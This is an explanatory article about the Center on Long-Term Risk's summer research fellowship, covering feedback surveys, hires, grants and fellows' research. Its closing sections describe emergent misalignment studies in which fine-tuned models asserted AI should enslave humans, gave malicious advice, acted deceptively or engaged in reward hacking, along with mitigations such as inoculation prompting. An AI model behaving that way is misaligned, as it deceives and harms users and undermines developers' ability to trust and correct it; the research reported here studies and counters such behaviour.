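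As of December 2026, applications for the fellowship are closed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us*, the 2027 round will open in March. *Work with us* describes the fellowship as eight paid weeks in London with a mentor, working on "one of our agendas".

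## What the surveys, careers and publications show

Fellows in the first three cohorts were very happy with the programme. Everyone in the 2021 cohort who answered the feedback survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) rated how glad they were to have taken part at 5 out of 5. They gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 for whether they would recommend the fellowship to a friend with a similar background. CLR reported averages of 4.8 and 9.5 for 2022. With only nine fellows that year, one or two less enthusiastic people could account for the drop from 5 to 4.8.

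A comment under the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s 2022 call for applications, written by the call's author, gave more detail about the first two cohorts. CLR had also asked fellows how valuable the time was compared with what they would otherwise have done.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who responded | 7 of 9 | 10 of 14 |
| Gave 5 out of 5 for being glad | 6, with one blank | 10 |
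| More than 30 times as valuable | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 30 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 10 times | 3 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 times | 0 | 1 |
| No answer on value | 0 | 1 |

It's hard to take the multiples literally. If twelve weeks at CLR were worth 10 to 30 times the alternative, a fellow would have needed two to seven years of the alternative to benefit as much. That might be true of someone who would otherwise have spent the summer in an unrelated job. But the respondents were guessing, and the 2021 fellows guessed within months of finishing, before they could know how their careers would turn out. According to the call, the form may also have influenced the answers, because it offered four grades above "about as valuable" and four below.

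Missing answers are a smaller problem. Four of the fourteen fellows in 2021 didn't respond, but even if all four had rated how glad they were at 3, the average would still have been 4.4. A bigger concern is that several respondents in both years were working for CLR, on trial there or living on a grant from it when they answered. The 2021 survey also asked for names, and only one person left the field blank. The 2020 survey was anonymous and its ratings were about as high, which suggests that the 2021 fellows weren't just being polite, although anonymity doesn't offer much protection in a group of nine.

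In 2022 CLR asked participants in its introductory course the same question about recommending the programme to a friend. They gave it 8.6, lower than the fellows' near-perfect 9.5. But CLR was paying the fellows £4,000 a month, and nobody has asked similar people who spent the summer elsewhere how glad they were. Large multiples also seem common at CLR's events. Participants in an s-risk retreat in October 2022 rated it, on average, about eight times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

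In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that "a more rigorous evaluation" of how the fellowship had benefited participants was still under way. Its reviews of 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 don't contain such an evaluation. The 2020 answers in the table may be part of its results, and the person who posted them said there had been no time to write them up formally.

CLR displays ratings from past fellows on its programme page, but its annual reviews contain no scores for the later cohorts. In the 2023 review, Clifton, then executive director, gave only the number of fellows. The trustees wrote in CLR's 2023 and 2024 accounts that the charity collects systematic feedback through surveys and interviews, but they included no results in either year.

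The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also publishes testimonials from seven fellows on its programme page, which give more detail about what people valued. Lewis Hammond had time for ideas that a doctorate left no room for. Megan Kinniment Williams found out which kinds of research were enjoyable, and Francis Rhys Ward got to know more people in AI safety. All seven testimonials are positive, as expected on a page meant to attract applicants. Five of the seven fellows later got a job at CLR or a grant from its fund.

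### Jobs and grants

CLR says at least four hires and two grants came "as a direct result" of the first fellowship. Later cohorts also supplied staff, though CLR hasn't published a full list for any year.

| Cohort | Hired by CLR | Later grants from the CLR Fund | Known moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | at least 4 | 2, by CLR's count | Michael Aird, to Rethink Priorities |
| 2021 | 3, including Nicolas Macé | Julia Karbing, Megan Kinniment Williams | Lewis Hammond, to the Cooperative AI Foundation |
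| 2022 | Mia Taylor | Sylvester Kollin, Nathaniel Sauerberg | Hjalmar Wijk, to ARC |
| 2023 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2024 | Niels Warncke | unknown | unknown |
| 2025 | Daniel Tan | Anders Cairns-Woodruff, Matt Hampton | unknown |

CLR hired at least ten of the 56 people in the summer cohorts up to 2025. About a quarter of the fellows in the first three cohorts joined the staff. CLR reports that most of the researchers it hired over a four-year period had been fellows. It also says that by late 2025 two former fellows, Tristan Cook and Warncke, were running much of the organisation.

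A grant shows that Warncke was in the 2024 cohort, which the calls and reviews had left uncertain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, the fund paid Warncke £3,200 in May 2024 for a project with CLR staff "before joining as a Fellow". Dylan Xu received $3,000 for the same purpose that July and was probably a late starter in the same cohort.

These numbers show that the fellowship has been CLR's main way of finding researchers. They are much weaker evidence that it made anyone a better researcher. CLR judges research ability both when it selects fellows and when it later hires, so many fellows would get jobs even if they had learned nothing over the summer.

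CLR didn't name the recipients of the two 2020 grants, but it funded three junior researchers that year. One of them, Johannes Treutlein, was a former employee, so the two grants were probably those to Rory Svarc and Anthony DiGiovanni. The fund paid both in August 2020, when Aird's fellowship had barely begun. Its managers said they knew Svarc from two application processes and had been impressed by DiGiovanni's fellowship application, earlier research and proposals. They didn't mention any work done as a fellow. If these are the right two grants, they resulted more from the selection process than from the summer itself.

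In February 2025, four months before the fellowship started, Tan, Warncke and Jan Betley shared first authorship of a paper that attracted a lot of attention in AI safety. CLR therefore had good evidence of Tan's ability before it offered a place. The fellowship may still have mattered, since Tan credits it with a new line of research and a long-term collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute.

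CLR also supported other fellows before or after their summer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the eight- or nine-week fellowship. Before joining the 2022 cohort, Nisan Stiennon had an $81,000 grant for a year's research, about eight times what a fellow earned that summer. Kollin, from the same cohort, later received £3,000 for independent research and £39,180 for a master's degree at the London School of Economics. Sauerberg received $15,277 in 2023 to replace teaching income and work on safe Pareto improvements, and was mentoring a fellow by 2026. The fellowship's main effect on people like Sauerberg may have been to keep them in the field.

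CLR has become more open about using the fellowship for recruitment. In 2025 it encouraged people who wanted a permanent post to apply for the fellowship. *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) gave the same application link for the fellowship and permanent posts. The fellowship helps CLR choose staff even if the training does little, because a mentor learns more from two months of someone's work than from an interview and an eight-hour test. But this means the high share of former fellows among new staff partly reflects how CLR hires.

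### What difference it made

CLR has called the fellowship a "springboard" to other organisations. In its review of 2022 it named four: the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research, which both work on technical AI safety; Rethink Priorities, a think tank; and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. CLR acknowledged in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed whether it made a significant difference to these careers.

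The fellowship probably made only a modest difference to some fellows. Hammond and Ward were already working on doctorates and went back to them. Hammond also joined the Cooperative AI Foundation part-time. CLR had helped set up the foundation, another charity had committed $15 million to it partly on CLR's advice, and three CLR staff were on the team that Hammond joined. The fellowship may well have led to that job, since it gave Hammond a chance to work with the people building the foundation.

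A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who reached the interview and narrowly missed a place. If both groups have done about equally well since, the fellowship is mostly picking people who would have succeeded anyway. Many of the rejected applicants will have joined other programmes, and the comparison should include those people because the fellows had the same options. One year's applicants would be too few to show anything, but there have now been seven rounds. CLR already has the names and scores, so it would mostly just have to look people up. Its annual reviews contain no such comparison.

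### What fellows published

CLR's programme page lists seven publications by six fellows that started as fellowship projects. It omits even some public work, such as Kollin's two posts on decision theory and the best-known project from 2025.

Publication counts also miss much of what fellows do, since CLR keeps a lot of its research private. Some fellows have also taken more than a month to begin what became their main project, which leaves less than a month of an eight-week programme to work on it. The published work is therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and CLR hasn't evaluated the rest very closely. In its review of 2021, CLR admitted that it had no systematic evaluation of its research and had failed to introduce one for lack of staff time.

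The most academic of the early projects is *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, which Julian Stastny and five co-authors finished in 2021. It's about AI systems that are willing to cooperate but disagree about what outcome is fair. Two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main-conference papers, but people outside CLR still judged this one.

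Cook's project was a model of expanding alien civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues had proposed that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they spread quickly, change the space they occupy and stop new civilisations from arising there. Any other civilisation would have to arise before the grabby ones reached its region, which might explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Cook rebuilt this model and extended it to estimate how likely a civilisation from Earth is to meet another.

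S. Jay Olson, who had written about extraterrestrial civilisations with the philosopher Toby Ord, cited the model and called it "fascinating and complete", and Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. CLR reported both reactions in a fundraising document, so they aren't a random sample of opinion. Cook had joined the staff by the time the model came out, so the model is only partly a result of the fellowship.

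Outside opinion of CLR's research as a whole was more mixed. In the same document, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and thought CLR occasionally made a little progress. But Soares also thought it spent effort on "what seem to me like obvious dead-ends".

It is easier to see what came of the 2025 fellows' work because many other researchers were studying the same problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. In the abstract, which Willison (2025) quoted in a blog post that February, they reported that on questions unrelated to code, the model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They called this emergent misalignment.

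Tan and colleagues developed a remedy called inoculation prompting from work that Tan began during the fellowship. If training examples contain insecure code, for instance, the researchers add an instruction to write insecure code, then leave that instruction out when they use the model after training. The insecure code in the examples can then count as obedience to an unusual request, so training on it is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

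Three of the four 2025 fellows, Tan, Cairns-Woodruff and Arun Jose, were co-authors, along with Warncke and others. Soligo (2025), who also studies emergent misalignment, called the technique "a surprisingly good mitigation" in a seminar talk. According to CLR, researchers at Anthropic found that the technique also worked against reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what its developers wanted, and against the wider misalignment this can cause.

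This is probably the fellowship's most influential public research so far. However, Anthropic did some of its work at the same time as CLR, so the technique would probably have come into use fairly soon without the fellowship. Developers also need some idea of what they are inoculating against, which isn't always obvious from the training examples.

Cairns-Woodruff's own project, mentored by Taylor, studied training data that looks harmless. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained several models to express unpopular tastes, and they became misaligned on other subjects too. Further experiments that varied the preferences suggested that their unpopularity was the cause. A developer who screened this data for harmful content would have found nothing obvious to remove, and so no reason to inoculate the model.

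Other experiments have produced related results. Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans, a co-author of the original paper, described an experiment in which Evans's team added 90 innocuous facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography to a model's training data. The model began to identify as Hitler. In an informal experiment, training a model to give crude but harmless answers also produced emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* used new, narrowly harmful datasets and found that general misalignment was a more stable and efficient solution for the model than learning only the narrow task. This supports the general phenomenon but doesn't directly replicate the finding about tastes.

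It's also unclear how much CLR can learn about s-risks from the result about tastes. A model that has learned to prefer what most people dislike might give contrary answers to many kinds of questions, and some of those answers would look misaligned without any malice behind them. CLR is mainly worried about AI systems that want others to suffer, and showing that unpopularity causes the effect doesn't establish whether the model is malicious or just contrary. In October 2025 the CLR Fund gave Cairns-Woodruff another $1,300 to study the causes of emergent misalignment and ways to prevent it.
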